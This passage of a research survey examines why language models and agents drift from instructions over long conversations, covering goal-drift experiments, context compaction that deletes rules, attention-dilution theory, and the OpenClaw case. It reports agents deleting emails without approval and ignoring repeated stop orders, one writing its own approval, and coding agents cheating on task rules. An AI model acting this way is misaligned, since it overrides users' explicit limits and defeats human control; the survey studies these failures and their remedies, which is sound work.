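Zhu also measured a rule's influence without asking the model about it, by replacing the rule with neutral text of the same length and comparing how often the output complied with and without it. Suppose a model follows a rule in 40% of replies. If it also complies 40% of the time without the rule, the rule has no effect. If it complies only 10% of the time without the rule, the rule has an effect, but not a strong enough one. In either case, the model could answer a restatement probe correctly.

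### When a model has to keep its own list

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) report that a model almost never listed its rules correctly, which looks like the opposite of Kruthof's result. They ran Llama-3.1-8B through 240 scripted conversations in which the user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. At most three rules applied at any time, and programs checked every reply. The table shows the percentage of current rules the model followed at each turn.

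| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules followed | 88.7 | 84.2 | 80.3 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 68.1 | 65.3 |

This decline is steady, but conversation length may not be the only cause. The conversations began with one or two rules and could later have three, and models usually follow each rule less often when there are more of them. The conversations also ranged from four to eight turns, so the figures for the last turns come from fewer conversations.

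Varshney and Yadav then asked the model to begin each reply by listing the rules in force and the rules the user had withdrawn. Average compliance fell from 79% to 59%, and the model followed withdrawn rules more often. Only 0.3% of the lists were correct. The model left rules out, confused one type with another, and invented rules based on the content of the task. It always left the list of withdrawn rules empty.

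Only about four of the 1,438 lists (0.3%) were correct. Each list had to be in JSON, a structured data format, and match the correct answer exactly, including the type and settings of each rule. Nearly all of the lists at turn 1 must have been wrong, even though the user had just stated the one or two rules they had to contain. Without the list, the model followed 89% of the rules at that turn. Much of the difficulty was probably in converting the rules into the required format, so the 0.3% does not mean that the model had forgotten nearly all of its rules. A plain question in a separate copy of the conversation would have shown whether it could still restate them.

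Revisions to the rules cannot explain the errors at turn 1, but they may have made later lists harder to write. DriftBench's constraints never changed, so the model could copy them from one place, whereas Varshney and Yadav's model had to work out which rules still applied. Larger models sometimes make mistakes when information changes too. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions and got 36 wrong. Two judge models agreed that 16 of those errors came from failing to track changing information. Those 16 errors are about 5% of the questions, so revision alone is unlikely to explain a failure rate close to 100%.

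Model size may also matter, since all of DriftBench's models whose size is public have at least 70 billion parameters. In Zhu's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B still followed a withdrawn requirement in 1% of programs when the user had imposed two requirements, and in 40% when the user had imposed eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in about 600 programs each. But these results concern behaviour, not the ability to restate a rule. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to give small and large models the same restatement task.

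The kind of rule also affects compliance. Xu and colleagues found that models met 90.6% of everyday requirements, such as keeping a persona or staying within a topic, more than twice the rate for format rules. Varshney and Yadav used only format rules, while most of DriftBench's constraints concern the content of a study, so the two experiments' compliance rates are not directly comparable.

An 8-billion-parameter model can learn to keep a list of which rules are in force. Varshney and Yadav trained Llama on examples of correct lists and then on its own successful replies. In new conversations with familiar kinds of rule, 92% of its lists were exactly right, but this fell to 51% in a test that included unfamiliar kinds. With familiar rules, it also followed 94% of the rules in force, up from 80% before training. However, it followed withdrawn rules 26% of the time, up from 11%, even though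 its lists usually showed that the user had withdrawn them.

This separates knowledge from behaviour more convincingly than a side question does, because the model wrote the list immediately before its answer, in the same reply. In a final round of training, Varshney and Yadav used pairs of the model's own replies. In most pairs, one reply followed a withdrawn rule and the other followed only the current rules, and they trained the model to prefer the second. The model then followed withdrawn rules only 4% of the time, but its lists were about as accurate as before, at 89%, so the training had changed how it acted on them. However, this failure was continuing to follow a rule that no longer applied, so the result does not show why models stop following a rule that is still in force.

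The answer to a restatement probe should stay out of the main conversation, because mentioning a rule can evidently change what a model does next. In another of their tests, they gave the untrained model a correct list of the current rules with each message, and it followed withdrawn rules 15% of the time. When they added the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, the figure rose to 38%.

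### How the human evidence differs

In the goal neglect experiments, people had to recall the rules from memory after the task. Duncan and colleagues found that they did so correctly in 65% of cases of neglect. A correct answer was evidence that the person had not forgotten the rule. A model with the brief in its context cannot forget it in this sense, just as a person could not if the rules were on the table in front of them, so a correct restatement rules out much less.

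The failures also differ in severity. People who neglected a rule in that experiment broke it on most trials, while a single stretched constraint is enough to count as a violation under Kruthof's measure. Stretching a constraint is closer to following a rule loosely than to ignoring it.

DriftBench also gave the models a reason to depart from the brief, because the user kept asking for additions that could conflict with it. Duncan and colleagues' participants had no competing request. GPT-5.4 rarely broke constraints under the same pressure, at least according to Opus, so the requests did not make violations unavoidable. But compliance in models such as Flash-Lite dropped as soon as the user asked for more novelty. Their violations may have more to do with which request they prioritized than with the kind of neglect seen in people.

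## Agents on long tasks: competing goals and deleted instructions

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email program or a code editor, and reading the results. It can work for hundreds of steps on one request, until its own actions make up most of its context. Some experiments leave the instruction in place during such a task and check whether the agent turns to a different goal. Others test what happens when the software running the agent deletes the instruction to save space.

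### Holding a goal under pressure

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the agent received a budget and bought or sold shares. Every stock offered either low emissions or high profits, so the trades showed which goal the agent was following.

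In one setting, the agent worked under pressure for 30 steps. It read news about more successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied investors, but received no instruction to change its goal. Another setting began with a temporary goal. For example, the agent had a system prompt instruction to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, and to minimise emissions from then on. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the agent had to notice for itself when to switch. A third setting combined the two, with pressure to keep pursuing the temporary goal.

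Arike and colleagues compared each test run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no temporary goal. They used two scores:

drift through action = B(baseline) − B(test)

drift through inaction = H(test) − H(baseline)

B is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its assigned goal. H is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks suited to the temporary goal. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test gets an action score of 0.2. Negative scores count as zero, so random variation can only raise the average.

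When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents under pressure had action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if told to maximise profits and 0.25 to 0.37 if told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", removed most of this drift. Agents had more difficulty switching from a temporary goal, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 runs. Its only failure was keeping a few old stocks in the hardest condition, after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

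Scores for inaction were consistently higher than scores for action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought the right stocks after the switch but sold fewer of the wrong ones as the temporary phase grew longer. The instruction to sell was the part agents neglected most, although it was a commission constraint, the type that held up better in Gamage's conversations.

At the end of each run in the combined setting, the researchers asked the agent which goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, whereas GPT-4o mini did in most runs. In Kruthof's experiment, models restated the rules correctly whether or not they followed them. However, the models in the two experiments were asked different questions, and an agent that has drifted may describe its current goal accurately and still be able to quote the system prompt.

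### Distance or imitation?

Arike and colleagues then tried to find out why a longer temporary phase caused more drift. They first replaced the phase with one user message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for every model, except for Haiku's failures to sell. Distance from the system prompt therefore explains little of the original drift. However, a repeated token is easy to ignore, so meaningful text might weaken the goal more.

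Next, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies. An agent that copies nonsense cannot call its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score. The test shows that agents imitate their own past replies, but not that they pick up a goal from them. Most of the correlations between this effect and the models' original drift were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the result "only suggestive evidence", though they also describe pattern-matching as the primary mechanism.

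In a third test, each of two models continued from the other's history. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a temporary phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had completed. Sonnet bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's history. Most of these differences were also not significant, and Sonnet did much better than GPT-4o mini with either history.

### Inherited drift

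Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made this kind of swap their main experiment and used newer models. They measured drift from the contents of the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

S is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that do not, and T is the total. The score is 0 if every investment suits the goal and 1 if none does.

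The agents had to maximise profits while investors and news reports pressed them to cut emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model showed little or no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini drifted and had each other model continue it for ten steps. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. All the continuations began from the same history, so they are weak evidence of how often other histories would have this effect.

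In a version with a 32-step temporary goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered fully within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, which raises their drift scores sharply. Suppose an agent inherits $300 million in the wrong stocks, invests $10 million correctly at each of ten steps, and sells nothing. It then holds $100 million in the right stocks and $300 million in the wrong ones, so its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (100 − 300) / 400 = 0.75. An agent can therefore have a high drift score even though it has recognised the right goal, because it hasn't corrected its predecessor's investments.

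Unclear instructions caused some of these failures. In a run without an inherited history, Qwen correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective and called two low-growth stocks "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Menon and colleagues had already added an instruction to the system prompt for agents to reallocate money from earlier investments. In a comparison under inherited pressure, this instruction made GPT-5-mini follow the goal consistently but made little difference to most other models.

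The most direct test of imitation used each model's own history. The model pursued profits for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the system prompt to demand low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning mostly switched too, and in one transcript it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profits.

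After the edit, the system prompt no longer contained the old goal, so the models that kept pursuing it must have picked it up from the rest of the context. They may have been copying their earlier reasoning as well as their earlier actions. The prompt told agents to reason aloud before each decision, so their history probably contained many statements that profit was the goal. The second phase also put pressure on the models to return to profit, and the basic pressure test had used only the profit goal.

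These results agree with those of Robinette and colleagues, who found that earlier replies affected compliance far more than length did. Imitation can explain why drift persists or grows, but not why the first lapse occurs. The newer models may have looked so stable on their own because they rarely made the first mistake, so they had no bad example to follow until the researchers supplied one.

### Why the instruction hierarchy was a poor guide

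Menon and colleagues also tested whether models that rank instructions correctly are better at resisting drift. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profits, and a user message immediately after it said to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen followed it next most often, although it had been among the models most prone to inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, but it had adapted reliably when the system prompt itself changed.

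The two kinds of test require different things of a model. In an inherited history, the system prompt competes mainly with a record of the agent's own behaviour, and the instruction hierarchy does not specify how much weight that record should have. A model can therefore rank a user's request below the system prompt and still continue a pattern that violates both. The comparison included only a few models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

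The effect of a bad history also depended on the task. In a second simulation, agents managed an emergency room queue and had to put insured patients first, while under pressure from messages to prioritise the sickest. Drift was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen showed notable, persistent drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The instruction is also ethically questionable, so drift may reflect a model's values more than a failure to track its goal.

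### How compaction deletes an instruction

In all of these simulations, the goal stayed in the system prompt. Agents on longer tasks eventually fill their context window, and the software then has to shorten the history. *CompactionRL* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with summaries, describes the usual procedure. Compaction begins when the remaining space falls below a threshold:

C − |h| < T

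C is the number of tokens the context can hold, |h| is the length of the history so far, and T is the threshold. With C = 200,000 and T = 20,000, compaction begins once the history passes 180,000 tokens. The software adds a request for a summary to the end of the history, and the model writes one. The software builds a shorter context from the summary and the most recent results, and the agent continues from that context.

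Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, note that most agent software replaces its context with a summary when the window is 90% to 95% full. In the software they used, the system prompt carried over to the new context, but the user's original message did not, so a rule in that message survived only if the summary repeated it. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a rule that one summary left out would normally stay lost.

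A rule can also remain in the context in a form that no longer works. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) distinguishes between rules that disappear, rules that become weaker, and rules that become attached to the wrong thing. For example, "delete nothing until I approve" might become "be careful when deleting", or a summary might apply the rule to a different inbox. Searching the new context for "delete" would find a match in both cases and so miss the failure.

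### Governance Decay

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often compaction leads an agent to break a rule it had been following. Each run began with a company policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then received a series of harmless tasks, followed by a request it could not fulfill without breaking the policy, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. It had to respond with one tool call, and a program checked the call for the forbidden action.

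Each model ran nine tasks three times in each condition, for 27 runs per condition. No model broke a policy that was still in its full context. The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model took a forbidden action when it had never been given a policy and when compaction had shortened the history containing the policy.

| Model | No policy | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 59 |
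| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 30 |

Chen suggests that compaction can be worse than never having a policy, since DeepSeek's rate was 59% (16 of 27 runs) after compaction and 37% (10 of 27) without a policy. This difference could be due to chance.

The summaries give stronger evidence that deletion was the cause. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each of 81 compacted contexts still contained the policy. The agents broke the policy in none of the 18 contexts that kept it and in 40% of the 63 that lost it. That 40% is close to the 47% rate without any policy, as we would expect if agents that lost the policy went back to their ordinary behaviour.

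Chen also edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. It also never broke the policy when given the full 5,900-token history. This rules out length as the cause in these short runs, but not in the far longer histories that trigger compaction in practice.

Another test had one model write the summary and another act on it. With GLM's summaries, violation rates were between 7% and 13% for all three agents. With DeepSeek's summaries, they were 93% for DeepSeek, 53% for GLM and 33% for Claude. GLM therefore appeared reliable largely because its summaries kept the policies. Chen attributes the failure to the summariser, not the agent, but the range from 33% to 93% with the same summariser indicates that the agent matters too.

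Compaction increased violations most for rules that models would not follow without being told to. It raised violations of five company policies, such as a spending limit or a rule to write only in English, by an average of 50 percentage points. Violations of four safety rules, such as a ban on revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because the models often refused those requests anyway. A safety test that uses only obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss most of this increase.

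The headline rate of 30% depends on how severely the software shortens the history. When Chen cut the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of policies that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The location of the policy also mattered. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user message, but did not increase when it was in a system message that compaction left unchanged.

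### Which rules do summaries leave out?

Salle and colleagues studied compaction on much longer tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate a program without copying the original, building a wrapper around it or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep any constraints that should persist.

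Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This difference between models may explain some of the apparent decline over successive summaries, because the GPT models compacted more often and so probably account for more of the later summaries.

In these runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so the missing rules did not explain the cheating. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating could instead explain the missing rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has less reason to include it in a summary.

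They also examined 44 real coding sessions and found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It omitted 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a missing feature requirement by reading the files it has already written, but a request to leave a folder untouched may exist only in the conversation.

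### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps rules out of the summary process. The software stores each rule separately, inserts it word for word after every compaction and checks that the new context contains it. This took about 47 tokens per compaction and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. It also worked when the software pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

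The software can only pin rules it recognises, and Chen notes that the method does not cover implied rules. The software must also remove rules that the user withdraws, because Zhu and Yuan found that models usually obeyed an outdated rule when software kept repeating it. Chen's agents made a single decision soon after compaction, so the experiment does not show whether a pinned rule would still work hundreds of steps later.

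### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that an AI agent had begun deleting emails from her inbox without permission. The agent, OpenClaw, is open-source and can operate a user's accounts. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Screenshots Yue posted show the agent running commands to move large numbers of emails to the trash. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running the commands, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

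Three accounts differ on what the agent did to the emails, and none establishes how many Yue permanently lost. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes an exchange in which the agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* states that it deleted hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single press report, records only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails.

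The explanation that compaction removed the instruction comes from Yue. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she said the much larger real inbox triggered compaction. This is plausible, but the real inbox also differed in its contents. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a post in which Yue raised another possibility. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she added, "Maybe I missed something".

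Afterwards, Yue asked whether the agent remembered the order to wait for approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply does not show that the instruction had survived compaction, because Yue's question had just repeated it. An earlier compaction also cannot explain why the agent did not obey the new orders to stop. The software may not have passed them to the model while commands were running, or the model may have received them and carried on. To determine what happened, investigators would need the compaction summary and the exact input the model received before each command.

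One case can show that an agent with access to real accounts may act against an explicit order and that its user may be unable to stop it remotely, but not how often this happens or what causes it. Yue's explanation is more credible in light of a simulation based on her report, described in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). The simulated user never approved any deletions. No agent deleted an email before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 continuations after it.

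When the researchers added the rule back after compaction, deletions still occurred in 13 of the 100. In one case, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually removed eight emails. Losing the rule therefore explains many but not all of the deletions, and restoring it was less effective here than pinning was in Chen's experiment.

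### Evidence from everyday coding

Studies of deployed coding agents suggest that lost context causes only a small share of the failures that users notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model found and labelled 16,118 such episodes. In 38% of them, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, for example by changing more of a database than the developer had allowed.

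Of all episodes, 4.3% were labelled as failures to carry earlier context forward, and 36.5% as failures to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. The second figure is less informative than it looks because that category was also where failures went if they fitted no other cause. The model's labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. A chat log also may not show what was in the model's input after a compaction, so some failures labelled as disobedience could have happened because the instruction had been deleted.

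Most of the sessions were short, with a median of three user messages in code editors and five in command-line tools, so many of these violations probably had little to do with long conversations. Constraint violations made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but this does not mean that agents were breaking constraints more often, because episodes of all kinds became less frequent per user message.

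In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) looked for violations that developers might not have mentioned. Many software projects include a file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of each session, often called AGENTS.md. The researchers turned instructions from these files into small programs and ran them on changes that agents had made to real projects. They could check 2,053 instructions, and average compliance was 59.8%.

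Very few instructions had a compliance rate near that average. Agents followed 54% of them in every relevant change, 37% in none, and 8% in some. Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions applied to just one change and could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other.

If agents often followed an instruction early in a project and dropped it later, more instructions should have had intermediate compliance rates. The split between high and low rates suggests that compliance depends more on an instruction's content than on chance lapses, but poor measurement may also have contributed. In a manual check, only 71% of the programs tested the instruction correctly, and a common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a strict requirement. An agent might also have complied with some instructions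 without reading them. Because the agent reloads the file in each session and the study examined only finished changes, these results cannot show whether compliance declined within a session.

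## Why a prompt's influence should fade: theory and its tests

Attention dilution, Gamage's explanation for the fall in compliance, starts from simple arithmetic. If t tokens follow a prompt of P tokens and an attention head weights all of them equally, the prompt's attention share is

share = P / (P + t)

A 200-token prompt's share is 10% (200/2,000) after 1,800 further tokens and 1% (200/20,000) after 19,800. Once the text after the prompt is much longer than the prompt itself, making that text ten times longer cuts the prompt's share to about a tenth.

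### How far a head can favour the prompt

A trained head can favour some tokens because it gives each one a score, called a logit, which the softmax function turns into an attention weight:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here sⱼ is the logit of token j. If every prompt token has a logit that is higher by s than every other token's, the prompt's share becomes

share = P eˢ / (P eˢ + t)

To keep a 10% share, the 200-token prompt needs an advantage of s ≈ 2.4 after 19,800 further tokens and s ≈ 6.3 after a million.

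Trained heads can produce advantages of roughly this size. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between each head's highest and lowest logits while Google's Gemma 2B read about 4,000 tokens of code. The difference averaged 5.7 across the model's heads, with a maximum of 14.8.

They also prove that no attention head can stay focused on a few tokens as the context grows indefinitely. If the logits never differ by more than δ, no token's weight in a context of n tokens can exceed e^δ/n. A transformer with a finite vocabulary always has some such limit, so every weight must approach zero as n grows. In a small experiment, they trained a model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention concentrated on the right item at those sizes but spread out over larger sets.

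Dilution is therefore certain eventually, but the proof does not give a useful estimate of when it will happen. With δ = 5.7, the upper limit on a 200-token prompt's share falls below 100% only after the context passes about 60,000 tokens.

### The cone argument

If attention were uniform, the prompt's share of it would shrink with every new token, regardless of who wrote the token. Li and colleagues instead found that the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped from one round to the next, and they looked for a geometric reason.

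Each token's vector can be pictured as an arrow from a common origin. The arrows for the system prompt point in similar directions, so they fit inside a narrow cone. Attention adds up earlier vectors with positive weights, and a sum of arrows from inside a cone also lies inside it. In a simplified transformer, the model's own text therefore stays within a slightly widened version of the prompt's cone. A user's message can add directions from outside, which widens the cone that holds the whole conversation, so the prompt's directions take up a smaller share of it.

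Li and colleagues estimate that each new dimension the user's text adds multiplies the size of the prompt's part of the cone by ε, a small number that describes how far the vectors may stray from the original cone. With ε = 0.1, three new dimensions shrink the prompt's part about a thousandfold.

Li and colleagues simplify the model heavily. They leave out the normalisation steps and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and assume that the attention matrices never push a vector out of the cone. In one version of the argument, they treat the user's tokens as random directions and show that these almost certainly fill the whole space after about four tokens per dimension. For LLaMA2-70B-chat, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 32,800 tokens, or eight times its context window. The size of a cone also differs from a share of attention, and they acknowledge that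 they did not track how the tokens spread out within the cone.

In the LongGenbench test, instructions did not hold throughout a single long answer, as they should have if the model's own text were harmless. The cone argument may explain some of the drop between rounds, but it cannot fully explain drift.

### Two prompts, one continuation

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. The title refers to black holes, which keep only a few properties of the matter that formed them.

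When a model writes its own text after each of two prompts, later differences between the hidden states may come from that text rather than from a lasting effect of the prompts. Xiang avoided this by placing the same human-written Wikipedia passage after both prompts and comparing the hidden states at matching positions, so any remaining difference must come from the prompts. The prompts in a pair were paraphrases, translations, unrelated sentences or sentences that differed by one word. Xiang tested 100 pairs of each kind, with eight passages per pair, and measured up to 1,024 tokens in the Pythia models and 2,048 in the Qwen2.5 models.

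The gap shrank approximately as a power law:

gap ∝ t^(−α)

A larger α means faster forgetting. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share falls at the rate given by α = 1. The table shows α for three models before training (with random weights) and after training.

| Model | State | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | Trained | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
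| Pythia-1b | Untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b | Trained | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Untrained | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. With α = 0.6, the gap at t = 10,000 is 100^0.6 ≈ 16 times smaller than at t = 100, compared with about four times smaller with α = 0.3. Training therefore made the prompt's influence fade faster in these models.

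The figure for t = 10,000 is an extrapolation, and the Qwen results are a reason to treat it with caution. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, forgetting slowed between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, with α as low as 0.24 in the first layer. Xiang ruled out three explanations and traced the first-layer slowdown to attention that varies by about 30% around the expected 1/t curve.

The decay rate barely depended on how much the prompts differed. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for unrelated sentences. Unrelated sentences produce a larger initial gap, but it fades at about the same rate. The gap between paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly, with an α of 0.59.

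These exponents describe only the part of the gap that is the same whichever passage follows. In the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m, the overall size of the gap fell more slowly, with α between 0.52 and 0.57. Some of the apparent forgetting therefore occurs because the gap changes direction from passage to passage, and information about the prompt may remain in a form that is harder to read.

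The content of the later text also mattered. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the passages, α in the last layer of trained Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48 for one-word changes, while untrained Pythia-160m was unaffected. Coherent text may give a trained model more to attend to in the recent text, which would draw attention away from the prompt, though Xiang did not test this. That explanation would fit Gamage's finding that tool descriptions caused more violations than a longer stretch of neutral padding.

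### What the theorem proves

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the gap in the last layer. For a model with L layers,

gap ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on t or P. The right-hand side goes to zero as t grows, so the two hidden states must eventually become almost identical if the text after the prompts is the same. The model's next-token probabilities must then converge too.

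The proof covers softmax transformers that normalise the input to each layer, as most current language models do. It requires the attention logits to stay within a fixed bound, which follows from the normalisation and the size of the weights. It also requires that the hidden states never come close to zero length before normalisation. Normalising divides a vector by its length, so a nearly zero vector would turn a tiny gap into a large one. Xiang checked this second condition on continuations of up to 1,024 tokens but did not prove it for all text. The theorem does not apply to attention restricted to a sliding window of recent tokens.

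The limit is useless at practical lengths because C is very large. It becomes informative only when t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest logits. In untrained Pythia-160m, Δ was typically about 2, so e^Δ was about 7. After training, Δ was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 and higher in the deep layers. Since e^17 is about 24 million, the limit for a 200-token prompt would become informative only after far more than 4.8 billion further tokens, and Pythia's context window holds 2,048.

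The logarithm also slows the decay. In a 12-layer model, the right-hand side falls only about sevenfold between t = 100 and t = 10,000, while a plain 1/t law falls a hundredfold. The theorem therefore neither predicts the measured values of α nor conflicts with them.

The theorem also holds the later text fixed, but in ordinary use the prompt affects what the model writes, which then affects what it writes next. Xiang let two small models write freely and trained a classifier to identify which of two prompts they had been given from a short stretch of the text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language with 81% to 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could no longer detect changes of detail, wording or genre. The test used only three scenes, but it suggests that a model told to write in French could continue in French mainly because its earlier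 text is French, much as Robinette and colleagues' models copied compliant replies.

### Direct reading and relay

A prompt can influence a later token in two ways. In direct reading, the later token attends to the prompt itself. In relay, it attends to a token in between that has already absorbed information from the prompt. Relay is impossible in the first layer because the tokens in between have not yet absorbed any of that information.

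Relay can offset much of the dilution. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a formula for how much each position contributes to the final token after several layers of uniform attention. Adding up the contributions of a 200-token prompt gives these shares, if one leaves out the residual connections that carry each token's own vector from layer to layer:

| Layers | Context of 20,000 tokens | Context of 200,000 tokens |
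|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 32% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 90% | 61% |

Adding layers raises the prompt's influence and adding text lowers it, which explains why Xiang's result only appears to contradict *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That paper proves that influence concentrates on the first token as layers are added and the length stays fixed, whereas Xiang adds text and keeps the number of layers fixed.

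Residual connections favour the most recent token, so the middle of the context tends to have the least influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) found in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that a theory that includes these factors closely matched the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. A system prompt at the start therefore tends to have more influence than a rule in the middle of a conversation, even though it is further back.

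Relay explains why untrained models forget so slowly. In untrained Pythia-160m, Xiang found that relay made up 73% to 97% of the late gap in the layers after the first. In the deepest layer, relay hardly faded (α = 0.01), while direct reading faded with an α of about 0.7. Early in training, relay began to fade, and α in the last layer rose from 0.41 to 0.68 between steps 128 and 512. In the fully trained model, direct reading and relay each contributed about half of the late gap, but they partly cancelled each other, so their separate decay rates are a poor guide to how the total fades.

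### Boosting attention to the prompt

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang cancelled it by adding this amount to the logits of the prompt's tokens:

boost = strength × ln((q + 1) / P)

Here q is the position of the attending token. At a strength of 1, the boost exactly offsets the growing length if attention is otherwise uniform. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows the results for the last layer of trained Pythia-160m. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

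| Strength | α, prompt boosted | α, control boosted | Perplexity, prompt boosted | Perplexity, control boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | +2.6% | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | +16.1% | +10.3% |

In the untrained model, a strength of 1 reduced α from 0.35 to 0.06, which almost stopped the forgetting. In the trained model, only a boost fitted separately to each head stopped it, and this raised perplexity by at least 140%.

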